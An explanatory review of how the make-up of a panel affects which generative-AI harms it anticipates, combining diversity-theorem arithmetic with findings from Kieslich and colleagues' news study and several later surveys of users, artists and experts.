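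Someone who has anticipated the harms of one chatbot will probably do better than average with the next, so expertise may count for more with familiar products, as it does on the smooth landscapes. This is a guess, and *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving* concludes that Hong and Page's models don't give reliable evidence about when diversity beats ability.

More modest claims are still defensible. Mayo-Wilson notes that the model at least shows that a team of the best individuals need not be the best team. Barrett (2025), in *What Can We Learn from the Diversity Trumps Ability Theorem?*, concedes that the theorem doesn't literally apply in realistic cases but defends a "baton-passing" mechanism, in which one person carries on where another got stuck.

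An organiser cannot work out from either claim how many consumers to invite. The model also describes a search for one best solution whose value everyone agrees on, but a list of harms has many correct entries, and people disagree about which ones matter.

### Averaging estimates

The diversity prediction theorem, which Hong and Page also present, concerns guesses at a number. If a group's answer is the average of its members' guesses, then:

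**crowd's squared error = average individual squared error − variance of the guesses**

Suppose 20% of an AI podcast's episodes contain an invented quote, and three people guess 10%, 25% and 40%. Their average is 25%, which is 5 points too high, so the crowd's squared error is 25. The individual squared errors are 100, 25 and 400, which average 175. The guesses lie 15, 0 and 15 points from their average, so their variance is (225 + 0 + 225) / 3 = 150. The crowd's squared error equals the average individual squared error minus the variance, or 175 − 150 = 25.

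The equation always holds, so the crowd's squared error is never larger than the average member's. But an organiser who looks for people who disagree can still end up with a less accurate crowd because, as Romaniega points out, changing the guesses to increase the variance usually changes the average error too. If the third person had guessed 70%, the variance would have risen from 150 to 650, and the crowd's squared error from 25 to 225. Page himself has warned against choosing a group only for its diversity.

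The theorem is relevant when a panel rates harms, for example by estimating how likely each one is, because one person's overestimate can offset another's underestimate. *When Does Diversity Trump Ability (and Vice Versa) in Group Decision Making?* cites earlier research in which diversity mattered more than individual ability for numerical estimates, while ability tended to matter more for difficult technical problems.

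A harm goes on the group's list even if only one person out of forty names it, whereas an average would dilute that person's answer with the other thirty-nine.

### Listing harms as a coverage problem

For a list, what matters is whether at least one person names the harm. Suppose person i names it with probability pᵢ, independently of the others. The panel misses the harm only if everyone misses it, so:

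**probability that the panel finds the harm = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)**

The first half of Hong and Page's proof uses the same reasoning. The panel's expected coverage is the average of this probability over all relevant harms.

As an invented example, suppose each developer has a 10% chance of naming harm A and a 1% chance of naming harm B, and these chances are reversed for consumers. The table shows how often panels of forty would find each harm.

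| Panel | Finds A | Finds B |
|---|---|---|
| 40 developers | 98.5% | 33% |
| 35 developers, 5 consumers | 98% | 58% |
| 30 developers, 10 consumers | 96% | 74% |
| 20 developers, 20 consumers | 90% | 90% |
| Any 40 people who each name A and B with probability 0.055 | 90% | 90% |

A group of forty developers almost never misses A, so the last few add very little. Replacing five of them with consumers lowers the chance of finding A by about one percentage point and raises the chance of finding B by 25. To find B 90% of the time without any consumers, the organiser would need about 230 developers.

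In the last row, everyone has the same chance of naming each harm, halfway between 0.10 and 0.01, so forty people with different jobs do no better than forty with the same job. Mixing jobs helps only when people in different jobs notice different harms.

Even where groups differ, the balanced panel isn't always best, because it is more likely than forty developers to find B but less likely to find A. If A could kill people and B was a minor annoyance, the organiser might reasonably prefer the developers.

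Nobody knows these probabilities for real groups. Studies that compare groups' lists, such as Kieslich and colleagues' study of news consumers, developers and content creators, offer some evidence, but a harm's absence from one group's list is weak evidence that the group can't identify it. In the example, there is a two-in-three chance that none of the forty developers mentions B, although each of them could have named it.

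### Correlated answers

The formula assumes that people answer independently, which is doubtful if they all read the same news. Suppose a relevant story is circulating in half of all weeks, and each developer names A with probability 0.19 in those weeks and 0.01 in the others. The average is still 0.10, but forty developers now find A only 67% of the time instead of 98.5%, because in weeks without a story they usually all miss it.

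A mix of participants can help here even if no group is better at noticing A on average, because the groups may notice different things in any particular week. Suppose consumers have the same probabilities as developers but follow different news, so that a quiet week for one group is no more likely than any other week to be quiet for the other. Twenty developers and twenty consumers would then find A 83% of the time.

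That benefit disappears if both groups follow the same story. Organisers can also reduce overlap directly by asking participants to consider different parts of the system, such as the script, the synthetic voices and the people quoted.

### Panels with noise

According to the formula, adding a person can never make a list worse, but in practice that person may take someone else's place. If each consumer named each harm with probability 0.01, replacing twenty of the forty developers with consumers would lower the chance of finding A from 98.5% to 90% and leave the chance of finding B at 33%.

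Participants also name implausible harms, and someone has to read them all. Suppose there are 100 far-fetched harms and each participant names each one with probability 0.02. Forty people would put about 55 of them on the list. The assessors could keep only harms that at least two people name, which would leave about 19 far-fetched ones. But this rule would also reduce the chance that B stays on the balanced panel's list from 90% to 66%. Checking each entry for plausibility takes longer but doesn't throw out a harm just because only one person noticed it.

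Larger panels may also find it harder to choose well from the ideas they produce. *The more the merrier?*, a study of groups whose members don't interact, found that large groups might not be preferable for complex problems whose right answer is hard to demonstrate. It will often be hard to demonstrate whether a harm is plausible.

### Listing alone or talking first

Discussion can make people less likely to name a harm. The first suggestion may steer everyone towards the same topic, and some participants may leave the thinking to others. In an extreme case, forty people sit at eight tables of five, and each table writes down only what its first speaker thought of. The panel then covers only what eight people would. If four of the first speakers were developers and four were consumers, the panel would have a 37% chance of finding A and the same chance of finding B, instead of 90% for each.

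But discussion also lets people combine what they know. Suppose one developer in ten knows that a model invents quotes, one reporter in ten knows that misquoted sources stop returning calls, and nobody knows both. People working separately would never list a harm that depends on both facts, however many of them took part. Forty developers couldn't find it through discussion either, because none of them would know how misquoted sources react. A panel of twenty developers and twenty reporters would have a 77% chance of including someone who knows each fact, and could then find the harm if its members put the two together.

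The idea behind Hong and Page's relay is most useful here for listing harms. In *Making the Difference*, Page attributes the benefits of diversity in problem solving to superadditivity, meaning that tools achieve more together than separately.

Experiments on other kinds of problem suggest that neither working independently nor building on other people's work is always better. Yahosseini and Moussaïd (2020), in *Comparing Groups of Independent Solvers and Transmission Chains*, compared people who worked independently with chains of people who each built on the previous person's solution. Which method did better depended on the problem's complexity and on an aspect of individual skill. *Network structure shapes the impact of diversity in collective learning* cites research in which groups did better on complex tasks when fewer of their members were in contact.

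In a simulation, Gomez and Lazer (2019), in *Clustering knowledge and dispersing abilities enhances collective problem solving in a network*, found that mixing solvers of different abilities worked best. But keeping solvers with similar knowledge together worked best in the long run because it preserved variety across the whole population.

An organiser could ask participants to list harms individually, then pass each list to someone in a different position, who adds possible consequences. If these readers can add entries but not delete them, the panel keeps everything that people noticed on their own.

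## What did consumers, developers and content creators foresee about generative AI in the news?

Replacing invented probabilities with evidence requires lists of harms from real groups. Kieslich and colleagues collected these for generative AI in the news by having news consumers, content creators and technology developers in the European Union each write a short story about a future harm.

The researchers collected the stories between 3 August and 10 September 2023, less than a year after the release of ChatGPT, and published the results in May 2024. At the time of collection, the EU's AI Act was still a draft and the 2024 European and American elections had not yet taken place. Participants read in their briefing that more than 100 million people had access to generative AI. More than a billion people now use AI, the AI Act is law, and the Washington Post has put AI-hosted podcasts in its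 app. A new sample would therefore probably produce a somewhat different list.

### Who took part

Kieslich and colleagues recruited 52 people for each group through Prolific, an online platform that pays people to take part in surveys.

| Group | Who qualified | Stories collected | Off-topic | Suspected AI use | Analysed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| News consumers | Any EU resident | 52 | 12 | 5 | 35 |
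| Content creators | Current or former journalists, creative writers, and people in copywriting, marketing or communications | 52 | 4 | 7 | 41 |
| Technology developers | People employed in the information technology sector | 52 | 4 | 5 | 43 |

These definitions are loose. Someone who once worked in marketing counts as a content creator, and someone who answers support calls for a software firm counts as a technology developer. Kieslich and colleagues don't mention any rule that kept journalists or programmers out of the consumer group.

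A trial run attracted too many people from lower-income countries, where the fixed payment of £11 was worth more. The researchers therefore sorted EU countries into three bands by average salary and recruited about 17 people from each band for each group. They also balanced the groups by sex and required fluent English. Even so, 46 of the 119 people in the final sample lived in Poland or Portugal. About nine in ten were white, and seven in ten had at least a bachelor's degree. The average age was 30 for consumers, 34 for creators and 35 for developers.

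### The writing task

Kieslich and colleagues asked participants to write a story of about 300 words in which generative AI creates risks or negative impacts for the news. Participants had to set it five years ahead in the society where they lived and draw on their personal or professional experience. The story needed a setting, characters with goals, and a plot leading to an impact. Participants could write in English or their native language, and the researchers translated the non-English stories with DeepL, a machine translation service.

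Everyone first read a briefing, which explained that generative AI could summarise, translate and personalise text, answer questions and make images or video, and described its problems with accuracy, attribution and bias. The researchers would judge how creative, specific, believable and plausible the stories were, and the writers of the best tenth would each receive a £2 bonus.

The groups received the same instructions, except that consumers had to make their main character a news consumer, creators a content creator, and developers a technology developer. The researchers added this rule after a pilot with 30 people in the Netherlands, some of whom had trouble imagining characters unlike anyone they knew. The rule probably made the task easier, but the difference in instructions could itself have led the groups to identify different harms.

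After finishing the story, participants answered two open questions in at least 50 words each. The first was what could reduce the risks in their story and who should be responsible. The second was whether a legal duty to disclose the use of generative AI would change the story.

### From 156 stories to 119

The researchers first removed 20 stories that had nothing to do with the news or with generative AI. Twelve of these came from consumers, who hadn't been chosen for experience with either subject. The consumers who remained may therefore have been better informed than consumers in general, or more careful readers.

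Next came stories that a chatbot might have written. The survey page already blocked pasting, so anyone using a chatbot had to retype its answer. Kieslich and colleagues also checked each story for four warning signs:

- GPTZero, a tool for detecting AI-written text, gave at least a 50% likelihood that AI had written it.
- The participant wrote it in under 20 minutes.
- The participant spent less than two minutes on the instructions.
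- The researchers thought it read like ChatGPT's answers to the same task.

They removed the 17 stories that had at least two of these signs. They report only the total, so the split in the table above was calculated by subtraction. Two of the signs measure only speed, so a copywriter who reads and types quickly could have had a story removed without using AI. Seven of the removed stories came from creators, slightly more than from either other group, although that could easily be chance.

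The researchers discarded nearly a quarter of the stories, including a third of the consumers' but only about a sixth of the developers'.

### Ten themes and fifty harms

Two of the researchers independently read 30 stories, ten from each group, and labelled the passages that described harms. After they agreed on a set of codes, one of them coded the other 89 stories and added codes as new harms appeared. All three researchers then discussed and edited the codes. They don't report how often the two readers agreed on the first 30.

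The final list has fifty harms in ten themes. Here, N stands for news consumers, C for content creators and D for technology developers.

| Theme | Found in all three groups | Found in two groups | Found in one group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well-being | – | Addiction (N, C); damaged reputation (N, C); physical harm (N, D) | Mental harm (N) |
| Labour | Job loss | Competition (N, C); loss of revenue (N, C); unemployment (N, D) | Changing job roles (N) |
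| Autonomy | – | – | Loss of orientation (N); machine autonomy (N); loss of control (D) |
| Legal rights | – | Legal action (C, D) | Copyright (N); freedom of expression (D); lack of regulation (D) |
| Media quality | Errors; sensationalism; bias or lack of diversity | Loss of human touch (C, D); credibility (C, D); clickbait (C, D); reframing (C, D); lack of fact-checking (C, D); over-personalisation (C, D); attribution (N, C); accountability (N, D) | Superficiality (N); ethics (N); confusion of journalism with advertising (C); explainability (C); journalistic integrity (D) |
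| Security | – | – | Cybersecurity (N); hacking (D) |
| Trustworthiness | Telling fact from fiction | Mistrust (N, D); over-reliance on AI (N, D) | Media fatigue (N); information chaos (C) |
| Politics | Misinformation; political consequences | Manipulation (N, D) | Opinion monopoly (N) |
| Social cohesion | Polarisation | Social divide (N, D); discrimination (N, D); real-world conflict (C, D) | Dissatisfaction (C) |
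| Education | Literacy | – | Critical engagement (N) |

Some of the distinctions are subtle. "Job loss" refers to individual characters losing their jobs, and "unemployment" refers to losses across an organisation or the labour market. "Media fatigue" means that people turn away from the news, and "mistrust" means that they stop believing it.

A letter shows that the harm occurred in at least one of that group's stories, so the list can't show which harms worried a group most. Readers have to rely on the researchers' descriptions for that, which use words such as "frequently" and "seldom" without giving counts.

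### What each group emphasised

Kieslich and colleagues found that consumers wrote the most about well-being and trust. In some of the stories about well-being, fake images lead to online harassment, then depression and suicide. In the stories about trust, readers can't tell real news from invented news and may give up on news altogether. The researchers suggest that consumers pictured their characters as users of the technology, and so described how it affected those characters personally.

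Creators focused on the quality of journalism. They described AI text that lacked a human touch, and newsrooms that cared more about publishing first than about being right. They also often wrote about job loss. In one story, the main character "eventually realized that he cannot compete with AI" and stops getting work. Security harms came up rarely, and the researchers attribute the mentions of them to the developers, whose stories included hackers who break into news organisations and spread false reports.

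The groups also shared many concerns. Nearly every story involved some loss of media quality, and misinformation was central in all three groups. Kieslich and colleagues list labour, politics, legal rights, education and social cohesion as themes that the groups mentioned about equally. They suggest that public debate explains the shared concern about disinformation and jobs, and that the remaining themes aren't specific to any role. The briefing may also have contributed, since all three groups wrote about errors and bias. However, only consumers and creators took up its warning about attribution.

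In many stories, one harm leads to another. For example, a news organisation under financial pressure uses AI without checking the output, errors spread as misinformation, and people become more polarised and sometimes violent. The researchers also looked at who was to blame. Some characters spread lies deliberately, often for a populist or right-wing party, while others failed to anticipate what the system would do. In one creator's story, a journalist has to choose between using an unreliable AI tool and doing slower research himself. Stories like this show why someone might knowingly take the risk, which a one-word entry such as "errors" would leave out.

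No story mentioned the environmental harm of generative AI, although several expert lists include it. Kieslich and colleagues suggest that participants may have known little about this harm, as earlier research found of the public, and that the study's instructions directed their attention to the news. Both explanations seem plausible. Even a participant who knew how much electricity AI uses would have had little reason to mention it in a story about the news.

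### What the list loses without one group

Kieslich and colleagues don't add up the letters beside the harms. The totals below are this reference's own count from their published table.

| Group | Harms found in its stories | Harms found only in its stories | Harms left on the list without this group |
|---|---|---|---|
| News consumers | 33 | 11 | 39 |
| Content creators | 26 | 4 | 46 |
| Technology developers | 30 | 5 | 45 |

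Of the 50 harms, nine came up in all three groups, 21 in two, and 20 in only one. Developers identified 30 of the harms. Consumers added another 16, and content creators added only four that neither other group had raised: confusion of journalism with advertising, explainability, information chaos and dissatisfaction.

Leaving out the consumers would remove the most from the list: mental harm, changing job roles, loss of orientation, machine autonomy, copyright, superficiality, ethics, cybersecurity, media fatigue, opinion monopoly and critical engagement. Leaving out the developers would remove loss of control, freedom of expression, lack of regulation, journalistic integrity and hacking. Consumers contributed the fewest stories, so a larger sample doesn't explain their longer list.

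At least two of the three groups touched on each of the ten themes, so an assessor who needed only the broad themes could have left out any one group. Content creators alone would have missed the themes of autonomy and security.

The count supports some of the researchers' descriptions better than others. Consumers named all four well-being harms, while creators named two and developers named one. Consumers also named the most trust harms. But creators named 12 of the 16 media-quality harms, only one more than developers, though creators may have written about these harms more often.

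The labour results are the most surprising, because consumers named all five harms while creators, whose jobs were at stake in many of the stories, named only three. Creators should have named the most if people mainly foresaw harms they were personally exposed to. Developers also showed little sign of holding back to protect their industry. They named 30 harms, including loss of control over AI and a lack of regulation, although nobody asked them about their own products.

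Each group wrote only about forty stories, so some harms would appear in only one group's column by chance even if the groups thought alike. Some harms also matter more than others, so losing "mental harm" from the list would be worse than losing "dissatisfaction".

### Where the table and the text disagree

The letters in the published table don't always match the researchers' text or the quotations they print beside it. The clearest case is security, which only developers raise in the text, but the table credits cybersecurity to consumers alone. The only quotation for the theme also comes from a consumer, whose story involves criminals hacking a radio station, although the table credits hacking to developers alone.

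Kieslich and colleagues write that content creators might find their work used without consent, but the table lists this copyright harm only for consumers. The quotation comes from a consumer's story about a man who recognises his own drawing in AI output. When participants were asked about remedies, Kieslich and colleagues found calls for copyright protection especially common among creators. The missing letter for creators therefore means only that none of their stories received that code, not that they were unaware of the problem.

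Other quotations raise similar doubts:

- The table credits "lack of regulation" to developers alone, but it quotes a creator who wrote that legislation was "severely lagging behind".
- It credits "superficiality" to consumers alone, but a creator complained of "shallow" AI writing.
- It credits "changing job roles" to consumers alone, but a developer described journalists who had to learn new technologies or lose their jobs.
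- It credits "real-world conflict" to creators and developers, but a consumer's story has tensions mounting until fights break out.

The quotations are labelled with a theme but not a specific code, so the researchers may have put some of them under other codes. They might have coded the shallow writing as a loss of human touch, for instance. But if the four quotations and the hacked radio station belong where they seem to, the number of harms found in only one group falls from 20 to 16, with consumers going from 11 to 9 and developers from 5 to 3. So a few coding decisions can noticeably change how distinctive each group looks.

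### Remedies

Many participants included remedies in their stories before being asked for them. A common hero was a brave investigative journalist who fights misinformation. The format may partly explain this, since stories tend to need a character who tries to fix things.

Kieslich and colleagues sorted the remedies into technological fixes, collective action, legal action and efforts to restore journalistic quality. Developers proposed by far the most technological fixes, such as fake-news scanners, automated fact-checking, more rigorous testing and models that correct themselves. They were also the main advocates of collaboration with journalists. Creators emphasised copyright protection. All three groups suggested collective action, such as protests and public education, and proposed regulation and lawsuits about equally often.

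The differences in remedies fit people's jobs more closely than the differences in harms do. That makes sense, because someone can learn about a harm from the news but is more likely to think of a fix they know how to carry out. However, the researchers give no counts for the remedies, so these comparisons rest on their impressions of how often each one came up.

Several of the participants' suggestions went beyond the European policy debate as the researchers knew it. Some participants wanted to limit access to generative AI to vetted people, or wanted newsrooms to avoid it when covering politics and war. One developer proposed a body of companies and civil society groups to set standards for AI development. Kieslich and colleagues also note that the stories often relied on collective action, while the AI Act focuses more on individual rights.

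*Envisioning Stakeholder-Action Pairs to Mitigate Negative Impacts of AI* (2025) later reused this approach with a narrower aim. Lay people read stories about harms from generative AI in the media, then proposed which organisations or people could act and what each could do. Before the next stage, the researchers set aside proposals that couldn't become policy, such as families confronting relatives who are addicted to AI-generated content. That is reasonable when the goal is legislation, but it removes some of the everyday responses that lay people are well placed to suggest.

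### Would a label help?

Kieslich and colleagues published counts by group only for the question about disclosure. They sorted the answers into seven categories, and the table combines the four smallest as "other". The percentages imply that they had 38 answers from creators, 39 from developers and 33 from consumers, slightly fewer than the number of stories.

| View of a labelling duty | Content creators | Technology developers | News consumers |
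|---|---|---|---|
| Highly effective | 13 (34%) | 17 (44%) | 13 (39%) |
| Partly or conditionally effective | 7 (18%) | 7 (18%) | 9 (27%) |
| Not effective | 11 (29%) | 7 (18%) | 5 (15%) |
| Other, such as unsure or not applicable | 7 (18%) | 8 (21%) | 6 (18%) |

The most common answer in every group was that labels would be "highly effective". Supporters mostly thought labels would stop fake news from misleading people. Sceptics expected readers to overlook labels or get used to them, and some who thought labels would be only partly effective compared them to the warnings on cigarette packets. Others doubted that anyone could enforce the duty to label, or pointed out that people who spread lies on purpose would ignore it.

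Creators were the most sceptical of labels, but the gap is small. If they held the same views as everyone else, a difference at least this large between their share of "not effective" answers and that of the other two groups combined would still arise by chance more than one time in ten. Creators may also have been more sceptical because they had written about different harms. Participants said whether a label would change their own story, so a creator who had written about losing clients to a cheaper chatbot could answer no and still think that labels help against deepfakes.

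The rule participants considered was also broader than the one that became law. It would have required any use of generative AI in creating content to be clearly visible. The final AI Act requires publishers to label deepfakes and AI-generated or AI-manipulated text on matters of public interest, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content*. These rules took effect on 2 August 2026. Montti (2026), in *EU Commission Article 50 AI Transparency Law Has Four Exemptions*, reports four ways publishers may qualify for an exemption from labelling.

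The law's penalties partly address the doubts about enforcement. Faegre Drinker (2026), a law firm, puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover. Generative systems already on the market had until 2 December 2026 to start marking their output, so it's too early to know whether regulators will impose penalties or whether readers will notice the labels.

Two of the three researchers helped test the final text of the law on their list of harms. In *Simulating Policy Impacts*, Barnett, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2024) had the language model GPT-4 write stories about the harms and then rewrite each one as if the law were in force. The stories for 39 of the fifty harms depicted the intended harm well enough to use. The 234 raters in the United States gave the original stories an average severity of 3.66 out of 5, and the rewritten ones scored 0.38 lower. Ratings improved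 significantly for labour and politics, among other themes, but not for security, education or social cohesion.

These ratings measure how people react to GPT-4's account of the law, which could be too hopeful. In one rewritten story, a fabricated political scandal carries a label, and all news consumers pay attention to the fact-check. Many of the sceptics in 2023 had doubted that people would do this.

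### The researchers' conclusions and the limits they admit

Kieslich and colleagues conclude that the three groups draw attention to different harms, and that this supports recruiting for cognitive diversity. They attribute the differences to people's roles and professional experience. The groups did list different harms, but the study did not separately measure how participants thought, so it can't establish that cognitive diversity produced the differences.

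Kieslich and colleagues also argue that they identified issues earlier lists had missed, particularly the economic situation of media workers and the moral trade-offs these workers face. They contrast their results with two literature reviews, one on language models and one on text-to-image systems, which they describe as focused on society and consumers. But the language-model review already had a category that included harms from automation, and a series of expert workshops they also cite had listed labour, creativity, trust and autonomy. The stories add detail about how these harms might reach a newsroom, which may be more useful than the category names. Kieslich and colleagues don't propose replacing experts. They argue that the two approaches complement each other, since environmental harms were missing from the stories.

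They acknowledge that most participants were white and well educated, and that people from marginalised communities might have raised harms that nobody in this sample did. They recommend targeted recruitment, or workshops organised with interest groups. All participants also lived in the EU, and national circumstances seem to have affected their stories. For example, participants from Poland connected AI disinformation with Russia's war against Ukraine. The sample was too small to analyse such differences systematically. They could still affect the comparison between groups, because 29% of the creators lived in Poland, compared with 14% of the developers.

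Kieslich and colleagues warn that the stories may not be fully plausible technically, legally or socially, and that nobody had yet rated how severe or likely the harms were. They suggest asking experts or members of the public to do this. Raters in the GPT-4 study found its stories fairly plausible, averaging 3.94 out of 5, but they did not see the stories written by consumers, creators and developers.

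## Do other studies find that position shapes anticipated harms?

The 2023 news study analysed only about forty stories per group, so its findings need support from other research. None of the studies below repeats its comparison of consumers, creators and developers, but several compare people in other positions or look more closely at one of these three groups.

Some researchers ask people to name harms, and others give them a list of harms to rate. The difference matters when recruiting a panel. If listeners name harms that developers don't, the organiser needs them when the team writes its list. If both groups name the same harms but disagree about how bad they are, listeners could join later, when the team rates severity.

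### What users and non-users of chatbots name

For *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks*, Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2026) surveyed 960 people in the United States in August 2025. They used Prolific, which also supplied participants for the news study. Each participant imagined one use of a fictional chatbot called Waso, such as asking it for a nut-free recipe before cooking for a friend with an allergy. About half, chosen at random, read only about the use and had to say what could go wrong. The rest also read about a failure. In the recipe example, Waso suggests a recipe containing a cereal with nuts. Everyone then described a possible consequence. The researchers wrote 24 scenarios to cover 12 kinds of failure, and eight specialists in responsible AI checked which failure each scenario illustrated.

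Participants mostly thought of failures that a user can see on the screen. Of the answers about what could go wrong, 26.7% mentioned invented or false information, and 27.8% mentioned poor output, such as text that sounds robotic. Few participants mentioned malicious use or developers who collect or use data improperly, although the researchers had written scenarios with both in mind. In one scenario, a student researching a current event receives long passages from a paywalled news article.

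Li and colleagues conclude that people's awareness of failures probably reflects what they have experienced. That fits the exposure explanation, because users see false answers directly but don't see developers gather training data. However, participants were asked for only one thing that could go wrong, so they may have known about harms they didn't name.

The survey also allows a rough comparison between users and non-users. The 62 participants (about 6.5%) who used no generative AI tools raised improper data collection more often than users did. One of them called generative AI "built on the theft of intellectual properties and plagiarism". Direct exposure to the tools doesn't explain this difference, because non-users have the least exposure and users can't see this harm. Li and colleagues suggest that the objection may put people off using the tools. If so, people's beliefs about harms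 also influence their position.

The sample included few non-users, partly because the recruitment notice mentioned generative AI. Of the participants, 85% had used ChatGPT, compared with 34% of US adults in a survey that Li and colleagues cite. A panel recruited the same way would include few people who refuse to use AI, even though such people seem to add something.

When participants explained their overall view of AI's impact, 11.6% mentioned environmental harm, almost as many as mentioned job losses (12.8%). Two years earlier, none of the 119 stories about AI in the news had mentioned environmental harm. Li and colleagues suspect that media coverage has since raised awareness of it. Asking a broader question probably also led more participants to mention it.

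The imagined situation also clearly affected which harms participants anticipated. Two scenarios involved a lapse in common-sense reasoning, but participants worried about injury in the recipe scenario and about false beliefs and wasted time in the trivia night scenario, where Waso denies that any African country begins with K. They tended to name the same consequences whether or not they had read about the failure. An organiser who wants a longer list of harms could therefore start by giving the same people more situations, which costs less than finding new people.

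### Students judging harms for other people's roles

Tantalaki, Vei and Vakali (2025), in *ECHO*, varied the roles participants were asked to imagine themselves in, rather than who participated. They recruited 251 students from two European universities, mostly with technical backgrounds, and gave them an hour-long lecture on AI bias and harm. Each student then judged two vignettes (short imagined scenarios) about a biased AI system for diagnosing disease or hiring staff. Each vignette assigned the student a role, such as patient, developer or healthcare institution, and asked which harms the system could cause them in that role. Students chose up to two harms from a list. Each vignette received about 16 responses, and the researchers pooled the students' answers with ChatGPT-4's.

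The table shows the top answers for one kind of bias, in which developers evaluate the system on data that don't represent the people it will serve.

| Role in the vignette | Disease diagnosis | Hiring |
|---|---|---|
| Patient or job applicant | Diminished health and well-being (56%), lost opportunity (56%), lost service or benefit (50%) | Lost opportunity (72%) |
| Developer | Increased labour (53%) | Increased labour (47%) |
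| Healthcare institution or company | Diminished health and well-being (61%) | Lost opportunity (61%) |

Students expected extra work for developers and more serious losses for patients and applicants. This supports one assumption behind the exposure explanation, that harms fall unevenly, or at least that people think they do. It doesn't show that patients and developers would foresee different harms, because the students had to say what people in each role would suffer. A real developer might well think of the patients first when asked about a faulty diagnostic tool.

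The result also suggests that changing the victim named in the question could be a cheaper alternative to recruiting participants by position. A fairly uniform group of students listed different harms when the question named a different victim. Real patients might still have chosen other harms, and Tantalaki and colleagues recommend repeating the study with people who hold the roles.

Some of the agreement between roles is misleading. Students often chose "diminished health and well-being" for patients, developers and healthcare institutions alike. Tantalaki and colleagues interpret this as psychological strain for developers and damage to reputation for institutions, so the same label covers at least three different harms.

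The statistical tests in *ECHO* compare kinds of bias within each role, using a lenient threshold of p < 0.10. Five of the eight tests meet that threshold, but only the one on stereotyping and similar harms to groups of patients (p = 0.001) would remain significant after a standard correction for running eight tests. Because none of the tests compares roles, the differences between the rows of the table are only descriptive.

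### Citizens in six countries

For *Anticipating Risks and Identifying Governance Measures for the Use of genAI*, Ullstein, Hohendanner and Grossklags brought together 284 lay people in Germany, Nigeria, Japan, India, Mexico and Bolivia between July and December 2024. Participants discussed either generative AI or facial processing (software that detects, recognises or analyses faces). They read background material, tried the technology and split into groups, mostly of four to seven. Each group picked a question, such as what would happen if facial processing became an established police tool. The group then mapped direct and indirect consequences, much as in a Futures Wheel, and voted on which mattered most.

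For facial processing, the groups raised concerns about misuse, inaccurate results, loss of privacy and freedom of expression, and economic and environmental risks. Participants in India and Germany were more critical than those in Bolivia, Nigeria and Japan. Even so, between 75% and 100% of participants thought facial processing could be part of a desirable future if it met certain requirements. For generative AI, the range was 96% to 100%. More than nine in ten participants wanted legally binding rules for each technology.

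These dialogues are limited evidence about which risks people name. Facilitators gave the groups cards describing risks from the academic literature, so experts helped shape the resulting lists. The organisers also mixed people with different levels of AI knowledge in each group, which makes it hard to tell whether the knowledgeable members named different risks from everyone else. Nationality also isn't a stakeholder position, although it may affect how someone expects the police to use a camera.

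### Creative workers

Recent research on creative workers describes their experiences well but usually lacks a comparison group. Jiang, Taylor and Agnew (2026), in *How Professional Visual Artists are Negotiating Generative AI in the Workplace*, surveyed 378 verified professional visual artists. Most of them strongly opposed using generative AI, and they reported added stress, fewer job opportunities, and pressure from clients, bosses and peers to use it. The exposure explanation relies on this kind of knowledge, which comes from harms people have already experienced. The survey can't show whether people outside the profession would have named the same harms.

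*Governance of Generative AI in Creative Work* (2025) lists the harms that creative workers around the world have raised: damaged reputations, lost income, plagiarism, copyright problems and fewer jobs. The table in the 2023 news study, by contrast, attributed copyright problems only to consumers.

A less obvious harm is being falsely accused of using AI. *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F*ck AI'?* (2026) describes artists under pressure to avoid AI completely to keep their credibility, while employers push them to use it. New artists without a recognisable style are more likely to be accused, and Black and other nonwhite authors have also suffered disproportionately. Outsiders could easily miss this harm, but they can also anticipate it. In one of the Waso scenarios, an art contest wrongly flags an original piece as AI-generated.

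Artists are more divided over AI than their loudest complaints suggest. The same paper cites a 2026 survey in which 99% of visual artists disliked AI and 85% refused to use it. But in a survey of about 250 artists reported in *When Algorithms Meet Artists* (2025), 46% agreed that AI art models were a positive development in art, and only 27% disagreed. In that survey, 61% saw AI models as a threat to art workers, so at least 16 artists agreed with both statements. Differences in questions, dates and recruitment could all have contributed to the contrast between the surveys. An organiser who invites one artist to represent all artists could get someone who dislikes AI or someone who sees it as a positive development.

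Employers name the same main harm. *Governance of Generative AI in Creative Work* cites a 2024 survey of creative-industry executives in which 75% expected generative AI to eliminate, reduce or merge jobs. An executive may see that as a saving, while an illustrator may see it as a disaster. If so, including illustrators would change how the panel rates job losses more than whether it lists them.

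### How AI experts rate risks

In the Delphi study *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, 272 experts rated a fixed list of 24 risks. They estimated how likely each risk was to cause catastrophic harm within five years, which could mean more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. Assuming nobody took extra precautions, they put the probability at 10% or more for 18 of the risks, including 21.5% for AI systems with dangerous capabilities.

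This panel can't show whether people at AI companies gave lower figures than academics, a difference that Tichy's older work on technology forecasts might lead one to expect. Only nine of the experts who gave their type of employer (4.0%) worked at frontier AI companies, which build the most advanced models, while 102 worked at universities. Experts also rated only the risks they knew about, and only 34 rated environmental harm. If frontier company staff were spread evenly across the risks, one or two of them would have been among those 34. The published severity ratings are for the panel as a whole.

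Regional comparisons would rest on just as little data. Although the experts came from 37 countries, 79% of those who gave a region were in North America or Europe. Three experts were in Latin America and the Caribbean, and two were in Africa.

In their written comments, the experts disagreed about who should bear responsibility. One argued that users should bear more of it than the developers of general-purpose AI, comparing developers to knife manufacturers, who would make only blunt knives if they had to answer for knife crime. Another thought responsibility lay overwhelmingly with "upstream" companies, as it does with social media platforms. The researchers published comments without identifying the experts, so readers can't check whether the knife argument came from someone at an AI company.

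There is one hint that specialising in a risk changes how people see it. Experts who said they had relevant expertise ranked overreliance on AI and its unsafe use 20th out of 24 risks for severity, but it ranked eighth when all the experts picked the three risks that concerned them most. Specialists may find overreliance less alarming than their colleagues do. The two questions also differed, and the researchers suggest that the second may have captured concerns that the severity scale left out.

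Experts and lay people mostly agree on who should act. The Delphi panel assigned the most responsibility to developers of general-purpose AI and to governments, regulators and standards bodies. In the survey by Li and colleagues, 48.9% of participants named governments or regulators and 46.7% named AI corporations, while only 11.6% named users. The lay participants answered an open question, so the experts' list can't have prompted their answers.

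### AI specialists and the public

The Pew Research Center (2025), in *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence*, put the same questions to more than 5,000 US adults and more than 1,000 US-based experts who had published on AI. Loakman and Lin (2026), in *Do as I Say, Not as You Do*, summarise the result as a clear gap in optimism between the two groups, particularly about medical care, education and the economy.

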